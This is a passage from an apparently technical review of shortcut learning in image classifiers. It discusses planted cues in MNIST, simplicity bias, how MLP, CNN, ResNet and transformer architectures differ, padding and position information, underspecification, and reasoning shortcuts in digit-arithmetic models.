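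Hidayat's result also depended on the loss function and the size of the network. The figures above are for mean squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct label. With cross-entropy, accuracy at eight backgrounds was 33.1 points lower for a single network and 51.1 points lower for the ensemble. Both scored about 38%, so the ensemble gave no benefit. Larger networks kept relying on the background at values of $N$ where the small CNN had mostly stopped.

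### How reliable the cue is, and when

In most of these experiments, the cue matched the label in every training image. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often it did by drawing handwritten digits with textured strokes and making the texture match the digit with probability $p$. In the main digit test, they turned images into lists of numbers in ten fixed ways, including raw pixels and seven pretrained networks, and trained only a linear classifier on the result.

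The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, when texture and digit matched as often as in training and when they conflicted. The last column gives the share of conflicting images that the classifier labelled by texture.

| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, conflict | Labelled by texture, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7 | 58.9 | 5.1 |
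| 50% | 86.1 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| 75% | 91.2 | 38.3 | 31.3 |
| 100% | 98.7 | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| 100%, degraded images | 87.3 | 3.8 | 79.6 |

Accuracy on data like the training data rises as accuracy on conflicting images falls, so selecting by the usual score would favour the classifier that depends most on texture. Making the training images less clear did not help, because the texture still predicted the label.

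The largest change comes between 75% and 100%. Park and colleagues measure the reliability of the texture by the information it carries about the label,

$$I = p\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten digits this is 1.72 bits at $p=0.75$ and 3.32 bits at $p=1$. The first 1.72 bits cost about 21 points of accuracy on conflicting images, and the remaining 1.60 bits cost another 38. A likely reason is that at 75%, a quarter of the training images contradict the texture and can only be classified correctly by the digit. At 100% there are no such images.

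This digit test varied the reliability of the texture but not its timing. To test timing, Park and colleagues trained small networks in two stages, and in the second stage the texture strongly predicted the label. When the texture had matched the label 25% of the time in the first stage, a small CNN correctly classified 63.3% of digits with conflicting textures after one pass through the second stage. Its accuracy on these digits was 12.5% when the first-stage match rate was 75%.

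The protection did not last in a similar experiment with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks first trained on images whose textures matched the class only at chance level classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly before the second stage, 4.7% after one pass of that stage and none after 48. The order of training can therefore delay a shortcut, but it did not prevent one in this test.

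### Why easily extracted features tend to win

Most of these studies attribute their results to what is often called simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the feature that is easiest to extract when several predict the label. One reason for this tendency is that each update in a softmax classifier is proportional to the prediction error. Once an easy feature has brought the probability of the correct label close to 1, the error is close to 0, and the weights that would have encoded a harder feature barely change.

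A two-number example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how strength and reliability combine. The label $y$ and the cue $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the cue matches the label with probability $\alpha$. A linear model receives the input

$$x = (\beta_c\, y,\ \beta_s\, a),$$

where $\beta_c$ is the strength of the intended feature and $\beta_s$ that of the cue. The cue dominates when

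$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

If the weights start at zero, the first update is proportional to $(\beta_c,\ \beta_s(2\alpha-1))$, so the condition means the cue starts with the larger weight. To meet it, a cue that matches the label 75% of the time must be more than twice as strong as the intended feature, while one that matches 95% of the time must be more than about 1.1 times as strong.

The same model shows why removing a cue and reversing it can give different results. If the cue always matches the label in training, the weights on the intended feature and the cue stay in the ratio $\beta_c$ to $\beta_s$. Without the cue, the score is a positive multiple of $\beta_c^2\,y$, which always gives the right label. With the cue reversed, the score is the same multiple of $(\beta_c^2-\beta_s^2)\,y$, which gives the wrong label whenever the cue is stronger than the intended feature. The intended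 feature in this model has no noise, unlike handwriting, so the model cannot reproduce the ResNet's failure after the pixel was removed.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily it can be extracted and its predictivity as how reliably it predicts the label. A network may favour a highly available feature even when another predicts the label better. The paper derives this bias for MLPs with one hidden layer, but not for linear networks. The two properties can be hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a cue's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased.

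"Easy" needs a definition that doesn't depend on knowing which feature won. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define it by how much data a network needs to learn the feature. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule has a fixed cost $L$ for describing the rule itself, and an extra cost $D$ per training image for the labels it predicts poorly. For $N$ images the total is

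$$L + ND.$$

Suppose the cue is cheaper to describe but predicts less well than the digit. The digit then becomes the better choice once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{digit}}-L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}}-D_{\text{digit}}}.$$

If the digit rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the cue rule but saves half a bit per image when encoding the labels, it becomes the better choice beyond 6,000 images. When both rules predict the labels perfectly, the digit rule saves nothing, so the shorter cue rule remains better for any number of images.

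Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with a planted colour and a small pattern in the last column of pixels. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their settings. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

### Results that complicate the explanation

More training data can make a network rely on a planted cue. In a second set of tests by Marty and colleagues, the pattern at the edge predicted the label better than the digit did, but it came in many versions that the network had to memorise. With moderate amounts of data, the networks' bias toward simple rules kept them relying mostly on the digit, but they shifted to the pattern when they had more data.

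The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights, can also decide which feature wins. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the sizes of the different components of each update. They started with the theory of a two-layer linear network, in which a component of the data with strength $s$ is learned under gradient descent as

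$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(s/\sigma_0-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is its tiny starting value. The time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so strong components come first. Under a simplified form of Muon, $\sigma(t)=\min(t^2, s)$, and all components grow at the same rate until each is complete.

The researchers added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that depended on the label. In the swapped test set, each digit had the pixel assigned to the digit before it. A small CNN trained with SGD labelled more of these images by the digit than by the pixel, even after 100 passes through the data. When trained with Muon, the network followed the pixel more often. With a brighter pixel, the result reversed, and the network trained with SGD relied more on the pixel while the one trained with Muon recognised digits better.

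This differs from Wolff and Wolff's result, which also used SGD but produced a network that relied on the pixel rather than the digit. The two experiments used different architectures, learning rates and starting weights, and it isn't clear which of these mattered. In Monin's experiment, too, many networks used the digits before the pixel. A single pixel may not be the easiest feature for a network to learn, even though it is simple to describe, because it affects very few of the network's inputs.

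A network can also learn a feature without using it to choose the label. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the CNN's last hidden layer and could read off both the digit and the pixel perfectly, even on images where the two conflicted. The network's output depended on the balance between the two features. In Du's network, by contrast, retraining the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

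Researchers also disagree about the experiment that did most to establish simplicity bias. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of 0s to photographs of cars, and 1s to photographs of trucks, so that either half of an image predicted the label. They found that the networks relied entirely on the digit, and that changing the photograph had no effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses only the strongest components of networks trained on this dataset and finds that the networks do generally pick up information from the photographs. The two results are compatible if a network represents the photograph but gives it too little weight to change the answer.

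### Planted cues and natural ones

Nearly all of these cues, such as an extra pixel or a photograph, can be removed without changing the digit, but removing the bright middle of a 1 would break it. A planted pixel is also identical in every image of its class, while the ink in the middle of a 1 varies with the handwriting and is correlated with the ink above and below it. The best single pixel for separating 0 from 1 is right about 99% of the time, and the exceptions could matter, as they did when textures matched 75% of the time instead of 100%.

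Wolff and Wolff's findings suggest that a network should tend to rely on the bright middle of a 1, because it covers several pixels and centring keeps it in the same place. This extrapolates from cues that were separate from the object. In a 1, the shape and the bright middle are partly the same thing, so it is less clear what it would mean for a network to prefer one over the other.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares several datasets that are built to contain a known misleading correlation and used to test remedies for shortcuts. The best methods on one dataset often did poorly on another, and some of the datasets did not meaningfully measure how well a method worked. A result about one planted cue may therefore not hold for another planted cue, let alone a natural one.

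Du expects the extreme behaviour in these synthetic datasets to be hard to observe in practice, and Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to the cues they added. Half-inverted MNIST shows that a network can learn one digit as the reverse of another when doing so helps it classify the training data. Measuring how strongly a network responds to a planted cue cannot establish how often networks do this on unaltered digits.

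## How fully connected, convolutional and residual networks differ

Du found that a ResNet and an MLP learned the same rule on half-inverted digits. Different architectures can therefore learn the same shortcut, but some may learn it more easily than others. A rule that needs one hidden unit in an MLP can take several layers in a CNN, while other rules are simpler for a CNN. Since training tends to favour features that are easy to extract, the architecture can influence which shortcut a network learns.

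### Fixed pixels in an MLP

Each unit in an MLP's first hidden layer has its own weight for every pixel, so a single unit can hold the whole nine-pixel template for 0 and 1, or any other rule that compares the ink in two fixed sets of pixels. Recognising an upright line wherever it appears is much harder, because weights learned at one position don't help detect the line at another. The whole-digit features that Olah and colleagues found in small MLPs are consistent with this.

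An MLP also has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Let $P$ be a fixed shuffle of the 784 pixels. Since

$$W_1x = (W_1P^\top)(Px),$$

shuffling the first-layer weights in the same way turns a classifier of ordinary digits into an equally good classifier of shuffled ones. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, and gradient training treats all pixels alike. An MLP should therefore learn shuffled digits, which nobody could read, as well as ordinary ones.

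In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan tested this by applying the same fixed shuffle to every training and test image. The CNN closely followed VGG16, a standard plain CNN that ends in fully connected layers, and the MLP consisted of only those final layers. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | CNN, ordinary | CNN, shuffled | MLP, ordinary | MLP, shuffled |
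|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The MLP's accuracy hardly changed, as expected from the algebra. The CNN lost accuracy on all three datasets and scored below the MLP on each. Its filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling scatters those patterns across the image. On CIFAR-10, replacing the convolutional layers with two layers of more widely spaced filters raised accuracy on shuffled images to 62%.

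Shuffling the pixels lowered the CNN's accuracy on MNIST by only 1.3 percentage points, to 98.2%. Shuffled digits have no visible strokes, so even a CNN can classify MNIST accurately from the values of fixed pixels, without any recognisable shape. This does not show that the CNN trained on ordinary digits did so, since it could have used the strokes.

### What a filter does with reversed brightness

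A filter $k$ with bias $b$ gives a patch $p$ of the image the response $k\cdot p + b$. For the negative of the patch, the response is

$$k\cdot(1-p)+b = \sum_i k_i + b - k\cdot p.$$

An edge filter measures the difference between two sides of a patch, so its weights usually add up to about zero. If they add up to exactly zero and there is no bias, reversing the patch only changes the sign of the response. The ReLU step that follows, $\max(0,\cdot)$, turns every negative response into 0.

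A row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. The table gives the outputs of three filters after ReLU for a bright one-pixel-wide line and for its negative. In both cases, the background continues on both sides.

| Filter | Bright line: 0 0 1 0 0 | Dark line: 1 1 0 1 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge: −1, 0, 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Bright line: −1, 2, −1 | 0 0 2 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Dark line: 1, −2, 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 0 0 |

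The edge filter responds where the image goes from dark to bright, which is on the left side of the bright line and the right side of the dark line, so reversal moves the response by two pixels. After reversal, the bright-line filter no longer responds to the line itself and responds weakly on either side. If the network also has the dark-line filter, reversal only swaps the two filters' outputs, as in the on-off network of Babaiee and colleagues.

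Filters whose weights don't add up to zero also respond to the background. For example, a filter with nine weights of 1 and a bias of −4 gives no output on a dark background, but an output of 5 everywhere on a bright one.

CNNs can learn filters of both polarities without any special design. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues matched each filter in AlexNet, an early CNN trained on photographs, with the filter whose weights were most nearly opposite. In the first layer, the paired filters were often close to exact opposites, which was not true of random filters. The pairing was weaker in deeper layers. Shang and colleagues suggest that the network learns such pairs because ReLU discards half of each filter's responses.

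Photographs contain both dark and bright lines, but every stroke in MNIST is bright. A digit network should still benefit from edge filters of both polarities, because each stroke has two sides, but a filter for dark lines should be less useful. Shang and colleagues did not examine digit networks, so this is only an inference.

They did propose a replacement for ReLU that keeps both polarities. It passes on both $\max(0,r)$ and $\max(0,-r)$ for each response $r$, so one filter can replace two of opposite sign. Their network's average error on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.20% to 9.44% with half as many filters.

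Another option is to pass on the absolute value $|r|$. A patch and its negative then produce the same output if the filter has no bias and its weights add up to zero. A network whose first layer contained only such filters could not use polarity to tell a bright middle from a dark one. On CIFAR-10, absolute values gave an average error of 10.26%, about the same as ReLU, although Shang and colleagues found them worse on a larger collection of photographs. They tested neither design on negatives.

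### Pooling and batch normalisation

Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average. This makes a CNN less sensitive to small shifts, including the two-pixel shift of the edge response in the example. Global pooling reduces each filter's whole output to one number.

Global average pooling can even hide the reversal completely. Take a filter without a bias whose weights add up to zero, and keep it inside the image. If the dark margin is wide enough, each stroke pixel meets every weight once, so the responses $r$ add up to

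$$\sum r = \Big(\sum_i k_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big) = 0.$$

The positive responses therefore have the same total size as the negative ones. For the original image, ReLU keeps the positive responses. For its photographic negative, every response changes sign, so ReLU keeps the ones that were originally negative, and both images have the same average. In the table, the bright-line filter's outputs add up to 2 in both columns. Global max pooling would still distinguish the two images, because the largest output is 2 in one column and 1 in the other.

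The equality holds only when pooling comes directly after the first layer and there is no bias. Reversal changes how the first layer's outputs are arranged, and a second convolutional layer responds to that arrangement.

Global average pooling also makes a different shortcut easy. Averaging the output of a filter that copies brightness measures the total amount of ink, and a 0 usually has more ink than a 1. The negative of either digit is far brighter than both originals, so a network that labels images with many bright pixels "0" would label both negatives "0". The bright-middle rule would instead swap their labels. Different architectures can therefore fail on negatives because of different shortcuts.

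The first step of batch normalisation is to subtract each filter's average response $m$. Reversing the image changes a response from $r$ to $C-r$, where $C=\sum_i k_i+2b$. If the network recalculated the average on a batch of negatives, it would get $C-m$, and the difference

$$(C-r)-(C-m) = -(r-m)$$

would no longer contain the constant. Every filter would then behave like one whose weights add up to zero. Since a finished network keeps its training averages, however, the extra response to a bright background remains.

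### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues trained an MLP and a CNN on 4,000 images that could be classified by either shape or position. Each image was 200 by 200 pixels and contained a star or a moon. The 2,000 stars were always in the top-right or bottom-left quarter, and the 2,000 moons were always in the top-left or bottom-right. In the shifted test set of 2,000 images, either shape could be anywhere.

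The MLP had three layers of 1,024 units. The CNN had three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of 5 × 5 that moved two pixels at a time, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. Both networks reached 100% on the training images. On the shifted test set, the MLP scored 51.0% and the CNN 100%.

A single template can produce the MLP's result. If the weights are +1 in the two star quarters and −1 in the two moon quarters, every training star gets a positive score and every training moon a negative one. The template ignores shape, so it is right about half the time when positions are random. To use shape, the MLP would have to learn what a star looks like at thousands of positions.

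In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues write that a convolutional network would be "prevented from taking this shortcut by design". This is nearly true of the CNN they used. Each output of its third layer depends on a 29 × 29 pixel window, and the averaging discards the window's position, so a shape well away from the border gives almost the same result wherever it is.

The CNN may have achieved its perfect score without using shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the moons were smaller than the stars, so a network could also solve the task by counting bright pixels, which global average pooling makes easy. Varying the sizes of the shapes would show whether the CNN relied on pixel counts, but the shifted test set varied only their positions.

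### How a CNN can use position

Convolutional networks can still learn rules based on position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, put the same patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. A network with one convolutional layer, a single 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly.

The network can do this because of the image border. A filter centred near the border extends beyond the image, where most CNNs fill in zeros (zero padding). If the filter's only nonzero weight is in its bottom-right corner, its output is a copy of the image moved two pixels up and two to the left. A single bright pixel in the top-left corner moves out of the frame, while one in the bottom-right corner remains, so the largest output depends on which corner the pixel was in.

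For a one-dimensional filter of width $2k+1$, the number of weights that meet the $a$-th pixel from the border is

$$C(a)=\min(a+k,\ 2k+1).$$

A filter with a width of five applies three weights to the outermost pixel, four to the next, and five to every pixel further in. One layer can therefore detect the border only from nearby, but each additional layer extends that distance.

Kayhan and van Gemert measured this reach by adding wider and wider black borders to the images. A ResNet-18 trained on the task could still distinguish the positions 128 pixels from the border. BagNet-33, a ResNet variant limited to windows of 33 × 33 pixels, failed far from the border. The CNN in the star and moon experiment had a window of about that size. In MNIST no pixel is more than 14 pixels from the border, so even a fairly shallow CNN can reach the border from any position.

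In another test, Kayhan and van Gemert showed that CNNs can classify images by position instead of by the intended rule. One class had a red block to the left of a green one, and the other had the colours reversed. In the 2,000 training images, the blocks were always near the top for the first class and near the bottom for the second, so a four-layer CNN with global max pooling could use either colour order or height to tell the classes apart. The table gives the CNN's accuracy, in per cent, on test images with the same heights and with the heights swapped.

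| Treatment of the border | Same heights | Swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Standard zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrapping round to the opposite side | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Wider zero padding, so every pixel meets every weight | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With standard padding, the network relied mostly on height. With wider padding, it could not use height and learned the order of the colours instead, though its accuracy on the ordinary test set was lower. The star and moon CNN may have avoided relying on position partly because shape, or size, was easier for it to detect than the order of two colours.

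Networks trained for other purposes also retain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two networks trained to recognise objects in photographs, then trained a small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' features. The correlation between the predicted and true positions was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when the extra layer received the image directly. Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation to 0.381.

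The unpadded network in the colour test relied on position almost completely, so a convolutional network can encode position without padding. A pixel near the border is still multiplied by fewer weights than one in the middle, which gives the network information about position. A later paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), therefore goes too far when it concludes that a lack of padding prevents a network from encoding position.

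Global average pooling does not remove position information either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 was trained to identify where in a grid a small photograph was, using only the averages from its last convolutional layer. It was right every time, even with 49 possible positions. Averaging removes the coordinates, but different filters can respond to objects in different parts of the image, so the network can identify the position by which averages are high. Randomly shuffling the averages before the final layer reduced accuracy on the 49 positions to 21.4%. Because these networks were trained specifically to find positions, the result doesn't show whether a CNN would learn to represent position from digits, only that it can represent it.

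Many digit networks, including LeNet-5 and the CNN in Casper's puzzle, can use position more easily because they have fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, with separate weights for each position. Such a network can detect brightness with a filter and then use the filter's output only from the middle of the image, so it can still learn the bright-middle rule.

### The same cue in three architectures

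In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared MLPs, CNNs and vision transformers on MNIST and three other datasets. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Suhail and Sethi added a white 4 × 4 pixel square to every training image, at a position that indicated the class. The square covers 16 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, about 2%.

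All three types of network were almost perfect on test images with the square and much less accurate without it. On every dataset, the drop was largest for the vision transformers, smaller for the MLPs and smallest for the CNNs. The CNNs' advantage over the MLPs is consistent with the star and moon result, but they still relied on the square. A higher learning rate and longer training each increased the drop in all three architectures, so the ranking may depend partly on how the researchers trained each network.

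Suhail and Sethi also tried to reconstruct what each network had stored. They trained a second network, called a generator, to produce images that the classifier would confidently assign to each class. The CNNs' images kept recognisable parts of the original objects, the MLPs' images mixed such parts with the planted square, and the vision transformers' images consisted mostly of distorted traces of the square. This agrees with the accuracy results but is weaker evidence, because the images were compared by eye and did not depend only on the classifier. The generator's training also rewarded smooth and varied images.

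In a short follow-up with the same title, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) also planted a brightness cue by changing the intensity of one region according to the class. This cue is closer than an added square to a bright middle, but they reported results by architecture only for the square. They also tested vision transformers without positional encodings, the values that mark where each patch came from. In the abstract, they describe these transformers as especially prone to shortcuts, but in the results section they place them close to the CNNs and rank the transformers with positional encodings worst. The results section is more plausible, because a network without positional encodings cannot easily use the square's position.

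The ranking is less consistent on other images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained three residual CNNs and two vision transformers on images of birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird, and of skin lesions, where coloured stickers appeared only beside benign ones. On the group of test images with the worst results, accuracy for birds was 46% to 70% with the CNNs and 65% to 66% with the transformers. For lesions, it was 22% to 42% with the CNNs and 12% to 16% with the transformers.

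Le and colleagues then looked for the units that had learned the cue. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they made a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it and calculated the share of the highlighted area that lay on the cue. In a ResNet-18 trained on the lesion images, this share ranged from 0 to 0.8 across units and averaged 0.40. Some units responded mainly to the sticker, others mainly to the lesion, and many to both. In a vision transformer the average was 0.23, and few units were clearly specialised.

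Disconnecting the ResNet's most sticker-focused units raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a sticker only from 37% to 40%. When Le and colleagues removed connections throughout the network that seemed to carry information about the sticker, accuracy on malignant lesions without a sticker fell from 57% to about 49%, so some of those connections had also helped to recognise the disease. A shortcut can therefore be hard to remove from a CNN even when some units respond almost only to the cue. The comparison with transformers is less certain because their heatmaps were more spread out overall, which lowers the measured share whatever the units have learned.

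### What residual connections change

Following the additions in a ResNet through all $L$ blocks gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l).$$

If global average pooling and a linear layer come next, each logit is the sum of a bias, a term for $h_0$ and a term for each block. A simple feature from an early block, such as the brightness of an area, can reach the logits directly, whereas in a plain CNN every later layer has to pass it on.

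The additions make this easier, but with enough filters, plain CNNs and residual networks can compute the same rules. A plain CNN can copy a feature to the next layer with a filter whose only nonzero weight is a 1 in the centre, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. A residual block can remove its input by including $-h_l$ in $F_l(h_l)$.

The additions could matter for reversed brightness because $h_l$ in the formula above can be negative, so a later block can detect a negative response using weights of the opposite sign. But many ResNets apply ReLU after each addition, which discards negative responses just as a plain CNN does.

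Residual connections also make padding hard to avoid. The network can add $h_l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ only if they have the same size, and a filter without padding shrinks its output. For this reason, Islam, Jia and Bruce removed the padding only from VGG16. They found a higher correlation for ResNet-152, but that network is also far deeper than VGG16, so the result does not show that the additions preserve position better.

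Nobody seems to have tested whether ResNets and plain CNNs differ in learning one digit as the reverse of another, or in how much they rely on a planted cue in digit images. Two studies of other kinds of images included both designs and found that they behaved similarly.

Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, compared VGG19, which is a plain CNN, with ResNet-18 and GoogleNet, which processes its input with filters of several sizes in parallel. They made the images with cellular automata, rules that fill in an image row by row and set each pixel according to a few nearby pixels in the row above. The networks had to distinguish these images from copies with the pixels shuffled. For a rule with $n$ possible pixel values and $k$ neighbours, Lei and colleagues measured the difficulty as

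$$S=(1+k)\ln n.$$

The simplest rules, with two values and two neighbours, have $S=2.08$. The networks began to fail as $S$ approached 10.

The researchers then filled the left part of each image with one rule and the right part with another, so that either part was enough to classify the image. GoogleNet's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the easier rule alone, even when that rule covered only a fifth of the image. When the two rules were about equally difficult, GoogleNet did worse than on the easier one alone. VGG19 and ResNet-18 behaved similarly.

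Lei and colleagues conclude that training unavoidably draws networks towards the simplest strongly predictive pattern. However, they inferred which rule the networks used from overall accuracy, without changing one part of the image and leaving the other intact. They also found that a VGG19 pretrained on photographs favoured patterns in the top-left corner, further evidence that a plain CNN can depend on position.

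In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in the frequencies of an image, the wave patterns of different widths and directions that make up the image. For each of ten classes of photographs, they found the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to a network. A network shown only those frequencies still recognised container ships and Siamese cats, but it also tended to give those labels to other images filtered in the same way. They found such shortcuts in VGG16, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

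Testing on negatives could miss a shortcut of this kind. Reversing an image's brightness changes its average level and the sign of every other frequency, but not the strength of those frequencies. A rule that used only their strengths would therefore give an image and its negative the same label, even if the rule ignored shape.

The networks in both studies also differ in depth and in their final layers, so similar results don't prove that the additions have no effect. The single-pixel experiments with Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-20 and a small plain CNN don't show whether they do either, because the two networks differed in more than architecture. A direct test would be to train one network with and without the additions on the same planted cue, keeping everything else the same and repeating the training from many starting points. The network would have to be fairly shallow, because very deep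 networks are hard to train without the additions.

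## Why accuracy misses these rules and which tests find them

To compare two networks in this way, researchers need to know which rule each one has learned. They can't learn this from accuracy on the ordinary test set if the rules agree on every image in it. They can use other tests, though some popular ones give less information than they seem to.

### Rules that agree have equal accuracy

Suppose two rules $f$ and $g$ give the same label to every image $x$ that the test distribution can produce. Then $f$ is right exactly when $g$ is right, so

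$$\Pr[f(x)=y] = \Pr[g(x)=y],$$

where $y$ is the true label. The two rules also get identical scores on any sample, whether it contains ten images or ten billion.

If the rules disagree on a share $d$ of the images, their accuracies can differ by at most $d$. A random sample of $n$ images contains no disagreement with probability $(1-d)^n$. If they disagree on one image in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. A larger test set is more likely to contain one, but when $d$ is zero, a sample of any size will contain none.

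The 3 × 3 grid has only two ordinary images, the 0 and the 1. Three rules classify both correctly:

- Rule A labels an image "1" if the centre pixel is lit.
- Rule B labels an image "1" if the difference template gives it a positive score.
- Rule C labels an image "1" if exactly one column is fully lit and the columns next to it are dark.

| Image | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "0" | "0" | "0" |
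| 1 | "1" | "1" | "1" |
| Negative of the 0 | "1" | "1" | "0" |
| Blank | "0" | "1" | "0" |
| 1 moved to the left column | "0" | "0" | "1" |

All three rules have 100% accuracy, but testing a classifier on both the negative 0 and the blank image is enough to identify which rule it follows. Some unusual images, such as the negative of the 1, don't help. That image has two lit columns, and all three rules label it "0". If a dark line on a bright background still counts as a 1, even rule C is wrong about this image, because it describes only bright strokes.

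Many other rules fit the data equally well. The grid has 512 possible images of lit and dark pixels, and the data fix the labels of only two. The other 510 can have any labels, so $2^{510}$ different rules have perfect accuracy. The architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure determine which one a network learns.

This problem is called underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by how many ways of fitting the data lead to different predictions on data from another distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in practice in groups of deep networks that scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests.

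Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from ordinary data alone. If two rules fit the data but disagree on a share $R$ of a set of edited images, any predictions for that set must be wrong on at least a share $R/2$ of it under one of the two rules. More data of the same kind can't lower this limit. On the grid, rules B and C disagree on all three of the unusual images in the table, so the predictions of someone who has seen only the 0 and the 1 must be wrong on at least two of the three under one of these rules.

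Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained CNNs on images of three coloured MNIST digits. If the first digit was below 5, the label depended on the left of the other two digits, and otherwise it depended on the right one. The label recorded whether that digit was 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and lower digits were always greenish.

With up to 60,000 training images, the CNNs made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. On images with one digit edited, their answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as a rule based only on colour would. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the error rate on edited images fell to 3%.

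### Correct answers from misread digits

A network can also get the right answer after misreading the digits. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained small CNNs to read pairs of MNIST digits, using only the pairs' sums or products as labels. Label accuracy in training exceeded 99.8% in all ten runs of each task. Xu then tested each network on 2,000 held-out pairs and looked for cases where it misread a digit but still got the answer right.

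This happened in all ten product runs and in none of the ten sum runs. The total for products was 94 cases out of 20,000, and in every one the correct product was 0. One network, for example, read a 0 and a 1 as a 0 and a 3. The training objective helps to explain this. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the network gives to each digit being a 0, the probability of a zero product is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_2} = 1-p_1.$$

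Once the network confidently recognises the first digit as a 0, $1-p_1$ is almost zero and training hardly corrects its reading of the second.

A mistake is also easier to miss when the product is 0, because one misread digit can leave the product unchanged. For any other sum or product, two errors have to cancel. Xu calculated that independent errors, at each network's own error rates, would produce 6.2 such cases per run. The actual average was 9.4, so ordinary misreadings could account for about two thirds of them. When Xu changed the arithmetic so that 7 played the role of 0, all 33 cases in the new runs involved a 7.

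These were occasional misreadings, not a consistent swap of one digit for another. A network that read every digit $a$ as $\sigma(a)$ would get the sum of two equal digits right only if $2\sigma(a)=2a$, and their product right only if $\sigma(a)^2=a^2$. Either condition forces $\sigma(a)=a$. Consistent errors are possible only when some pairs are missing from the training data.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, MNIST-Half. Its training images show only four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. As *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes, three assignments of the digits 0 to 4 satisfy all four sums, and only one is intended:

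| 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Answer to 3+4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second assignment swaps 2 and 3 but still gets every training sum right. Testing one new sum, 3+4, distinguishes all three assignments. Labels for the digits themselves would also help. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit is enough to identify the correct assignment.

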